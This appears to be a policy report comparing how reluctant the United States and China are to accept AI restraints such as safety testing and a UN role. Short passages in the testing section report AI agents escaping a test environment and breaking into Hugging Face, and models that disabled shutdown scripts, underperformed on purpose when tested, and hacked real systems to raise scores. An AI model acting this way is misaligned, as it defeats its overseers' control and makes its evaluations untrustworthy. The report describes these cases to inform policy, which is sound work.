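In late 2024 China was probably the more reluctant state overall. The United States had a directive that applied to real weapons and had endorsed two summit texts and its own declaration. China had refused the second summit text and had published no rules for its forces. It appeared less reluctant only on the treaty, but its offer there would have restricted almost nothing.

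By late 2026 the United States had become more reluctant than China to join a common agreement. China's position had barely changed since 2024, apart from its openness in Geneva, so the shift came almost entirely from the United States. This ranking is based more on what each government would accept jointly than on what it does alone, because a matching condition depends on joint acceptance. A reader who gives more weight to existing safeguards could reasonably still rank China as the more reluctant.

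The gap between the two states is small, and the evidence is weaker than it is for computing power. The American delegation in Geneva said that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons during their meetings that week. If the two leaders signed even a modest commitment to such control outside the UN, it would suggest that Washington had objected more to the forum and to a treaty than to the limit itself. The deleted requirement that a person check targets before a strike would be a good test, since both armies would have to change how they work to meet it.

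## Which state is more reluctant to require safety testing?

Safety testing restricts a company less than most of the restraints discussed so far, because a model that passes can still go on sale. But a government can require a lot of testing without covering the most severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. We therefore compare whether each country requires companies to test their models and whether the tests cover these dangers.

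A tester can find out whether a chatbot produces insults by typing in questions and reading the answers. Testing whether a model can break into computers requires giving it software tools, a practice network and time, and seeing how far it gets.

### What China requires of a chatbot

China's main binding rules are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect in August 2023. A company that wants to offer a chatbot in mainland China goes through roughly these steps:

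1. It checks whether the Measures apply. They cover services for the public in mainland China, but not research or tools that a company never offers to that public.
2. If the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", the company carries out a security assessment. A general chatbot with millions of users would be hard to exclude.
3. The company files details of its algorithm with the internet regulator.
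4. Once the service is running, the company must remove illegal content, correct the model that produced it and report the matter. It must also explain its models and training data to inspectors who ask.

Regulators can suspend the service if the company refuses to correct a violation, or if the violation is serious.

China's April 2023 *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* would have made every provider submit an assessment before offering a service to the public. The final text requires one only for services that could sway or mobilise the public. The change suggests that officials cared more about a model's influence than its abilities. A mediocre chatbot with a large audience would need an assessment, but a model that was very good at biology might not if it had only a few hundred specialist users.

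The final text also doesn't specify when the assessment must happen, but in practice it seems to come before launch. The Kyrgyz news site 24.kg, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that companies must test their chatbots before releasing them.

### The pass marks

The details are in China's national standard for generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard is officially recommended, not mandatory, but its stated purpose includes supporting the filing process, so a company that ignored it would have to satisfy the regulator another way.

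The provider largely designs its own test. It writes at least 2,000 questions meant to draw out bad answers and updates them at least once a month. It also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. Testers then draw questions at random and count the failures.

| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
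| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by hand and by software | 1,000 questions for each check | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

With the smallest samples, a model can still pass if it gives 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and answers 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse. The limit on unnecessary refusals prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. The questions a general chatbot should answer must include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't simply make it avoid politics.

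### How much of the test is political?

The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups, and sets a minimum number of questions for each type.

| Group of risks | Types | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as copying protected work | 5 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 140 |
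| Wrong or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 40 |
| Total | 31 | 1,130 |

The first group makes up about 35% of these required questions, and discrimination another 40%. The provider chooses the subjects of the other 870 questions in the smallest permitted bank, so the political share of the whole bank can vary. Three of the eight types in the first group are plainly political: inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the country's security or image, and promoting separatism. Content moderators at American companies would recognize others, such as promoting terrorism or pornography.

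None of the 31 types is specifically about cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. A question about making a poison might fit under terrorism or harm to another person's health, but providers don't have to include one. The standard does tell companies to check their models for backdoors, which are hidden ways for attackers to make a model misbehave. This check helps protect the model from attackers but does not measure how much damage the model could do.

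The pass marks would be much too low for severe dangers anyway. A chatbot that gives 15 rude answers out of 300 is a nuisance, but giving working instructions for a biological weapon at the same rate could cause a catastrophe.

The exemption for research also matters because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A Chinese company that hadn't offered its model to the public could have the same accident without ever having had to submit an assessment to the regulator.

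### What China does about severe dangers

Chinese officials have written about severe dangers from AI with increasing urgency. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), China's 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework warned that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and seek power. The 2025 version added that such behaviour might follow a sudden leap in intelligence.

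A third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026), cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, performed worse on purpose when they noticed a test, and broke into real systems outside the test environment to improve their scores. It also warns that AI may improve itself faster than people can predict or control.

American officials have published few documents that describe these serious concerns so directly. But the framework also calls innovation the first priority, and says its purpose is to build consensus on how to manage the risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, thought the previous, non-binding version might indicate what future standards would contain.

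Xi Jinping himself raised loss of control over AI in a speech at the World AI Conference in July. According to *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of specialists at Stanford, this was his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. The forum also cautions that "control" can refer to political control or cybersecurity in Chinese policy, so he may not have meant what an American safety researcher would mean.

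Other evidence suggests that these worries have so far changed little in practice. Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, reported in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* that a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because the think tank considered it unlikely to happen soon. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found that regulators still focused more on content than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control, and that Chinese laboratories treated safety mainly as compliance.

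Of China's rules, those for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, come closest to requiring companies to address a severe danger. In May 2026 the internet regulator and two other agencies issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that high-risk sectors such as healthcare will face mandatory standards, filing and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves. Because the requirements depend on the sector where an agent is used, they could fail to cover a very capable agent in an ordinary office.

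China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, said it would be the world's first such standard. In November, *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), from the news aggregator AiSeek, described plans for a wider set of standards but gave no timetable. A draft isn't binding, but it is better evidence of where policy is going than another statement of principle.

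In China, tests for severe dangers appear to be voluntary for now. AI Safety in China reported that CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, has added frontier risks to its safety benchmark. Companies can register for its evaluations, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises. In May 2024, Zhipu (Z.ai) joined American companies in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to set limits on the risks they would tolerate, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set of commitments that included testing for severe threats, but no regulator enforces either set.

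Z.ai has since shown some restraint. In August 2026 it delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of cybersecurity risks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The company made this decision itself, so it is weak evidence of what Beijing would require.

### How American testing became voluntary

The United States looked for severe dangers earlier than China did. Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report the results of any tests on whether a model could help make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

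Biden's order required companies to report the results of "any tests" they ran, but it did not require them to run tests or hold back a model that did badly. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule for regular reporting in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Biden's officials also created the AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test major models before release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the change as a move away from regulation, but told the centre to keep making voluntary agreements with companies and to test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The new name therefore mattered less than the revocation of Biden's order, which had given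 the government a legal right to see companies' safety test results.

Interest in testing revived after Anthropic warned in April 2026 that its Mythos model was very good at finding weaknesses in software. The voluntary scheme Trump created in June gives the government access to some models for up to 30 days before release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026).

On August 4, White House officials explained to companies how the tests would work. The framework covers only closed models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, and the administration doesn't intend to publish it, Xinhua reported. According to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, officials said the framework would not apply to Chinese open-weight models. CNN's *Open vs. closed* reported that it left out open models in general, "at least for now".

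The exemption is easier to defend for Chinese models than for American ones. American officials have no practical way to make a Chinese company submit a model early, and they can download the weights and test them after publication. An American company could submit an open model before release, and that review would be more useful than a review of a closed model, because nobody can withdraw open weights after they are published. Exempting American companies suggests the administration wanted to help their open models compete more than it wanted to test them.

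The framework's narrow focus on hacking is another limitation. As sources described it, the framework would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was only average at hacking. The Commerce Department's centre might still test such a model under a separate voluntary agreement.

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, rejected a compulsory system. He said that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth, development and innovation" and be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials finished writing it. Rules about AI can go out of date quickly, but a law can require tests and let an agency update their content. The Chinese standard already calls for companies to revise their test questions every month.

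Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disagreed with Cairncross. He proposed an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises American stockbrokers, and wanted to give AI companies a significant say in it. If membership were compulsory, as it is for most brokers, the regulator could make voluntary tests binding.

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed another voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor might catch a company that skipped its own tests. But the accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding",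 NDTV Profit reported.

### Was testing really voluntary in 2026?

One objection is that the US government has acted far more forcefully than its documents suggest. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration blocked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June over "national security concerns", and restored access only after weeks of negotiation. It apparently used export controls, which are legally binding. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 the same month, citing a government request, as Expert Insights' *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos* also reported.

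In July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. An anonymous source told CNBC that it would also put the White House in charge of approving which companies could use new models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, and said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

The official's statement is hard to reconcile with what happened to Anthropic. After such a precedent, a company may submit its next model even if no law requires it. Suppose that a government review would delay a release by 30 days, and that skipping it carried a one-in-three chance of a ban lasting 120 days. The expected delay from skipping it would be

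1/3 × 120 = 40 days,

so the company would do better to submit the model. These numbers are invented, but Xinhua reported that some people in the industry did see a risk in releasing a model without the review.

Conduct is also the strongest kind of evidence in this report's ranking. The US government held up one of the country's leading AI companies for weeks, even though this somewhat set back a sector that it wants to win the AI race. Trump's former adviser David Sacks acknowledged this drawback in July, when a new Chinese open model nearly caught up with American ones. He wrote that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down".

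Still, pressure on a few companies falls short of a testing requirement. The administration hasn't published a standard that a model must meet, so the next developer can't know what would satisfy officials. Officials could also drop the practice without changing any rule. This seriously weakens any matching condition, because Beijing can't promise to test as much as Washington does if Washington denies requiring tests.

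We should also treat informal pressure on companies the same way in both countries. Chinese officials have their own ways of applying it, probably stronger ones. Counting only American pressure would favour the United States simply because its press reports more of what happens in private. The events of June 2026 therefore make the United States a strong 2 on the five-step scale rather than a 3, although it is closer to 3 on cyberattacks than its documents suggest.

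### Do state laws count?

California, New York and Illinois have passed binding laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their assessments of those risks when they release a new frontier model. These risks include help with biological weapons, serious cyberattacks and systems that escape their developers' control.

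SB 53 lets companies design their own tests and doesn't let the state block a release. But it is specific enough for someone to allege a breach, as a watchdog group did in February 2026 over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it had complied.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Most leading American developers are based in California or do business there, so they already have duties under California law concerning severe dangers. Chinese law does not impose these duties on their Chinese rivals.

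This should arguably raise the American score, because a restraint limits a company just as much when California imposes it. The Chinese government would presumably care more about what OpenAI must do than about which legislature decided it.

Ambition here means what a country would accept in an agreement with its rival, but California can't sign a treaty with China, and Congress can override its law. It would also be strange to give Trump's administration credit for state AI laws when his executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court.

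State laws therefore don't count towards the American score, but they do affect negotiations with China. If talks failed, these laws would remain in force, so American companies would still have some duties. They also make a federal rule easier to comply with, because the largest companies already do much of what it would require. A president who wanted to match China on severe dangers could start by applying California's requirements nationwide.

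### Why the answer flips

| Question | United States | China | More reluctant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies test their models before release? | 2 | 3 | United States |
| What does the government do about tests for severe dangers? | Strong 2 | Weak 2 | China, narrowly |

China is clearly ahead of the United States on compulsory testing. Its rules have applied since 2023, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks them. The standard is only recommended, which makes this rating of 3 slightly weaker, but the United States has no national equivalent.

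On severe dangers the order reverses, and China is the more reluctant country. Both governments rely on voluntary measures, so the comparison depends on what those measures involve. American officials have tested leading models for dangerous abilities since 2024, and intervened over some of them in 2026. China's state-backed tests for severe dangers are newer, and there is little public evidence that they have delayed a release. The American lead has shrunk since late 2024, when China would have scored only 1 and the United States still had Biden's executive order.

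The difference comes largely from what each government feared first. The Chinese Communist Party had long supervised what people could read online, so it extended that system to chatbots. American officials couldn't copy it, because the Constitution would almost certainly prevent them from requiring a chatbot to uphold political values. Their refusal to do so doesn't show that they are reluctant to restrain frontier AI. They became interested in testing because American companies built the models that were best at hacking.

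Neither national government makes companies test for severe dangers before release. China would probably find such a requirement easier to accept. It could add cyberattacks and biological weapons to its existing list of 31 types of risk, set stricter pass marks and use more realistic tests. Its planned standard for agents may do some of this. The current American administration would have to accept compulsory requirements, which Trump's order and Cairncross both rejected.

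The United States is therefore probably more reluctant than China to accept a binding agreement on severe dangers, even though it currently does more to look for them. This judgment is less certain than the scores in the table because China has not yet required its companies to test for these dangers. It would have to do so while they were trying to catch up, and many of them publish their model weights. If testing began to delay those releases, Chinese officials might become less willing to enforce the requirement.

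## Which state is more reluctant to give the United Nations a role?

A United Nations role in AI could range from a committee of experts that writes reports, which would leave all decisions with national governments, to an agency with inspectors and binding rules, which would take many decisions away from them. UN members have so far created two bodies for AI, and both can only advise.

### What the UN bodies can do

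The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created both bodies in August 2025. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. They write an annual report assessing existing research on AI's opportunities and risks, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. They therefore depend on what companies and governments choose to disclose about their models.

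The Panel presented its first report in July 2026, and *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. The software tasks that AI agents can handle double in size every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling agents lag behind. The Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. So a government could cite the findings in support of a limit, but it would have to propose the limit itself.

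The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a conference for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Its purpose is "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned", according to the founding resolution quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended the first session, in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The session produced a summary of the discussion by its two chairs, but no commitments. A second session will take place in New York in May 2027, and the Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that.

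Neither body can stop a company from training or releasing a model. The Security Council can bind all UN members, but the United States and China are permanent members, so each can veto any attempt to restrain it. To score 4 on the five-step scale, a state would have to support a new institution with binding powers or give up its veto on this subject.

### How the American position reversed

In 2024 the two governments backed each other's resolutions on AI. By 2026 they were voting on opposite sides.

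| Event | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution on safe AI, March 2024 | Led it | Co-sponsored it |
| Resolution on capacity-building, July 2024 | Co-sponsored it | Led it |
| Resolution creating the Panel and the Dialogue, August 2025 | Let it pass without a vote | Welcomed it |
| Vote on the Panel's members, February 2026 | Against | For |
| First Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Sent a White House adviser to speak | Sent an ambassador to speak |

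Sierra Leone's foreign minister later told the Security Council that 120 states had co-sponsored the American resolution and all 193 had joined the consensus, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript. The resolution's supporters agreed that the design, testing and use of AI should respect the UN Charter and human rights. The Chinese resolution was about capacity-building, or helping poorer countries get the skills, equipment and access to use AI. Neither resolution was binding or limited any developer, so each government gave up very little by co-sponsoring its rival's. But both had accepted a UN role in principle, and each would have scored 1.

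The Trump administration did not try to stop the Assembly from creating the two bodies. The resolution passed by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. American diplomats were evidently willing to stand alone that day, since at the same meeting the United States demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it.

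The next month Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). He also listed "so-called existential risk" among the "ideological fixations" he considered dangers to progress. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* noted that the American tone had changed since earlier debates.

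In February 2026 the United States insisted on a recorded vote on appointing the Panel's 40 members and called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with two abstentions. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour along with China and Russia, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

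Ukraine, which abstained, supported the Panel but objected to the expert whom Russia had nominated. The United States had a much broader objection, to both the Panel and the Dialogue as institutions. Its delegate said she objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", which leaves open whether Washington would accept a different one. But later that month, at a summit in New Delhi, Kratsios said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

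The United States still attended the Dialogue in July. According to Tanner and colleagues, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke there about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. The American position is awkward to score because the scale assumes that a state endorses a UN role before taking part in one, but the United States took part in a body whose legitimacy it had denied five months earlier. A score of 1 is a compromise between the 0 its statements deserve and the 2 it would earn for attending.

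The United States cooperates on AI outside the UN. It leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that work together on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. The United States and 34 other nations signed a statement in favour of growth from the group's June 2026 summit.

### What China means by the "main channel"

China's position has changed much less. Its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025 supported the Panel and the Dialogue before the Assembly had created them. The plan also calls on countries to "take the U.N. as the main channel", though this phrase appears in an article about helping developing countries and closing the digital divide. In a separate article on safety, the plan proposes risk assessments, a testing system and emergency plans but does not mention the UN. The plan therefore gives the UN a clearer role in spreading AI than in limiting it.

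Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, went further in the Security Council that September. He supported a "central role" for the UN in governing AI and called the Council's part in managing security risks "indispensable", according to the UN transcript. This position is easy for China to take because its veto would stop the Council from using that role against Beijing.

When the Assembly appointed the Panel in February, China asked the experts to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, returned to that theme at the Dialogue in July in remarks on "Bridging AI Divides", published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Other governments had similar priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that in the more than 1,500 written submissions received before the session, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other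 groups put safety first.

China scores 2 because it supports and takes part in bodies that can only advise. It does not score 3, because it has not accepted any duty to report to them.

### A separate organisation in Shanghai

China has also founded its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on July 16, 2026, in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), and Brazil, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*.

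Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed the agreement at the end of July. By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement at home, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

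Chinese officials present WAICO as an addition to the UN. Under the agreement, it follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and the Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that it will rely on the UN as its central platform. UN Secretary-General António Guterres came to Shanghai and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He probably would not have done so if he saw it as a rival, though he also has good reason to stay on friendly terms with Beijing.

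But WAICO is legally independent, so states outside it have no say in what it does. Those states include the United States and, as of July, every Western country. Tanner and colleagues see WAICO as part of a Chinese attempt to build an alternative structure for governing AI.

Whether WAICO competes with the UN will depend on the work it takes on. It could train engineers and build laboratories without getting in the way of the Panel or the Dialogue, which do neither. Work on standards is more likely to cause conflict. Kazakhstan's summary of the draft agreement, reported on Mail.ru, lists common approaches to governance and standards among the organisation's aims. If the members settled their positions in Shanghai and then defended them as a bloc in New York, they would leave the Dialogue less to decide, even if they never criticised the UN.

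WAICO could also give Beijing influence that a UN body could not. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* argues that an institution that spreads Chinese models abroad "can also meter" access to them. In October, the Chinese commerce ministry promised easier technology exports for cooperation among WAICO members, which fits this argument. China could hardly reward its partners this way through a UN body, since nearly every country belongs to the UN.

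All this may overestimate WAICO. Tanner and colleagues report that participants at a July forum thought it was more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. The participants also observed that China had helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

WAICO doesn't raise China's score, because it is not a UN body and there is no sign that it will limit what developers in its member states may build. According to the Kazakh summary, it also covers only civilian AI, so it would not restrict the members' armed forces.

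### How much is China's support worth?

Supporting the Panel or the Dialogue would not require China to stop anything it is doing. China also gains a large audience for its complaints about American policy. In the Security Council, Ma called for an end to "artificially imposed technological barriers", which would mainly mean American controls on chips. If the UN took up that cause, it would be restraining the United States.

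Chinese officials also attach a condition to their support. The Action Plan's article on the UN calls for respect for "national sovereignty and developmental differences", and a government could cite either one to turn away an inspector. The American delegate who opposed the Panel began her objection, "With sovereignty in mind". Although the two governments voted on opposite sides, both might cite sovereignty to refuse a UN inspector.

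One reason to give China more credit is that weak institutions can grow. The UN's climate panel was set up in 1988 to assess existing research. Its first report came out in 1990, and two years later governments signed a convention that requires its members to report their emissions. The AI bodies could develop similarly. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes that the first two sessions of the Dialogue should produce a global framework for evaluating frontier AI. If that happened, China would have helped build something that might eventually restrain its own companies.

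A little evidence suggests that China would contribute to such work. At a UN summit in Geneva in July, the Chinese state research institute CAICT launched an initiative to pool methods for evaluating AI models. The initiative is closer to safety testing than most of what Chinese diplomats have proposed at the UN, although joining is voluntary.

However, expanding the UN's role would need new decisions, and China could refuse to go along with any of them. The UN climate convention, for example, binds only the states that ratified it. A government can support a scientific panel because doing so looks responsible, then later reject a treaty based on its findings.

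American opposition also makes it less risky for China to support a UN role. The forum's participants doubted that the Assembly would achieve much on AI unless the two countries cooperated on particular issues. If Beijing expects Washington to keep the UN weak, it can call for a stronger UN while thinking it unlikely that one will emerge.

### The American case against central control

Kratsios argued that excessive regulation encourages centralisation and makes people more likely to use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He said little to support this, but there is a serious argument for it.

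If the UN had the power to license large training runs and its officials wrongly approved a dangerous method, every country would be exposed to the mistake. Under separate national rules, governments could compare results and correct their own mistakes. The UN licensing body would also control a technology that the administration expects to determine economic and military strength. Governments would therefore have strong reason to try to take control of the body, and authoritarian ones might succeed.

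Voting would also be a problem. The United States has one of 193 votes in the General Assembly but roughly 75% of the computing power in the Panel's list of large supercomputers. Most of the states voting on a limit would have no frontier developers and would lose little from it. They could therefore set the limit too low, though they would share the danger if it were too high.

This is a strong argument against giving the UN power to license AI, but it doesn't justify voting against the Panel. The Panel's forty experts summarise research and don't control anything, and their co-chairs have refused even to recommend policies. America's allies presumably don't want UN officials to run their AI industries either, but they voted to appoint the experts.

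American officials could answer that the Panel is only a first step toward something stronger. That fear is reasonable, and their delegate raised it about the UN resolution on military AI in 2025. But it relies on the prediction that the UN bodies will acquire real powers, and so does the case for giving China credit. As long as the bodies remain advisory, they are harmless, and neither the American refusal nor the Chinese support means as much as it would if they gained those powers.

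The alternative that Kratsios offered also raises a problem of control, because a country that accepted it would depend on decisions made in Washington. In New Delhi he urged countries to pursue "real AI sovereignty" by building on American technology, according to New India Abroad's *U.S. rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* points out that an executive order of July 2025 also aims to get other countries to adopt American standards and governance models. Tanner and colleagues report that after the administration held back Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, many of the states in Pax Silica wanted assurances that they would keep their access to American models.

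The American objection is also to international bodies, not to agreements between governments. Kratsios praised "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen". A limit that the two presidents negotiated directly would be consistent with that, so hostility to the UN is weak evidence about what Washington would accept elsewhere. His dismissal of existential risk is stronger evidence, because it would be a reason to oppose a limit agreed in any forum.

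The United States is clearly more reluctant than China to give the UN a role. The evidence is stronger here than on open-weight release, since it includes a recorded vote and repeated statements by a senior official. But China has only shown that it is more willing to take part in advisory bodies, and nothing in its record suggests that it would accept a body with authority over its laboratories.

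A better test would be a UN request for both states to report their largest training runs. A threshold of 10^25 operations would require both to disclose what their leading companies were doing, whereas China might have nothing to report at 10^26. China's answer at the lower threshold would be much more informative than its vote for the Panel.

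## What have both governments already accepted together?

A text that both governments accepted is better evidence of a possible minimum for an agreement than anything either says alone. If both endorsed a principle on the same day, an agreement containing it was acceptable to both that day. This is only a minimum because either government might have accepted more if someone had proposed it.

### Four AI summits

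Governments have held a series of AI summits since 2023, separate from the summits on military AI. Each produced a text with no legal force.

| Summit text | Signatories | United States | China | What it asks of states | Reason for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Identify shared risks from frontier AI and develop national policies | – |
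| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Work on thresholds for severe risks | China gave no clear public reason |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Refused | Signed | Make AI open, inclusive, safe and sustainable | Vice President Vance warned against excessive regulation |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Signed | Signed | Cooperate voluntarily on access to AI and on making it secure and trustworthy | – |

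The Bletchley Declaration is the most relevant of these because both governments signed it and it deals directly with frontier AI. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and says that developers have a strong responsibility to test their models. But it leaves each government to choose its own policies, so it scores 1 on the five-step scale for safety testing. The next day, a smaller group that included the United States backed a role for governments in testing models before and after release. China was not at that session, so we can't count its missing endorsement as a refusal.

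The Seoul statement went a little further. Ministers agreed to work on thresholds for when a model's risks would be severe unless its developer reduced them. Those thresholds could later become a rule about when to stop. China took part in the ministerial meeting but did not sign, perhaps because it thought thresholds went too far or because it disliked a process led largely by American allies.

The United States refused to sign the Paris text. Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. Britain also refused, but partly because it thought the text contained too little on national security. A government may therefore refuse because it wants more restraint than a text contains, though Vance's speech makes that an implausible explanation for the American refusal. The Paris text also dealt more with access and sustainability than with catastrophic risks,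 so China gave up little by signing it.

The United States signed the New Delhi Declaration in the same week that Kratsios rejected global governance of AI. These positions were largely consistent, because the declaration relied on voluntary initiatives. Both countries had earlier signed a stronger warning about frontier AI at Bletchley, when models were much less capable.

### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, and discussed AI's risks and global governance, according to *世界周刊* (2026), a programme by China's state broadcaster, CCTV. They issued no joint statement. In their separate accounts, American officials complained about China's misuse of AI, while Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on China's technology.

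The two presidents reached a more definite result in Lima that November. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that states should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The second statement is too vague to break, but a government would plainly break the first if it let a computer launch a nuclear weapon without a human order.

The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. An AI system could still misread radar data and generate a false warning of incoming missiles, and a human president would then decide how to respond based on that warning. Neither government agreed to let the other inspect its command systems, so each has to trust the other to comply.

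The United States committed first, pledging in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human "in the loop". In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said that Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. China joined the commitment about six months later.

This is the closest thing in the record to a successful matching process, and it began with an American promise. Washington lost nothing by going first, because the promise didn't depend on China's answer and presidents have little reason to want a machine to make this decision for them. Going first on a cap on computing power would be much riskier for a government.

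### The summits of May and September 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026 restarted the talks. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* reported that China confirmed afterwards that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI, and that both were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit describes the wider relationship as based on "fairness and reciprocity", much as Beijing does, but neither government has said what that would mean for AI.

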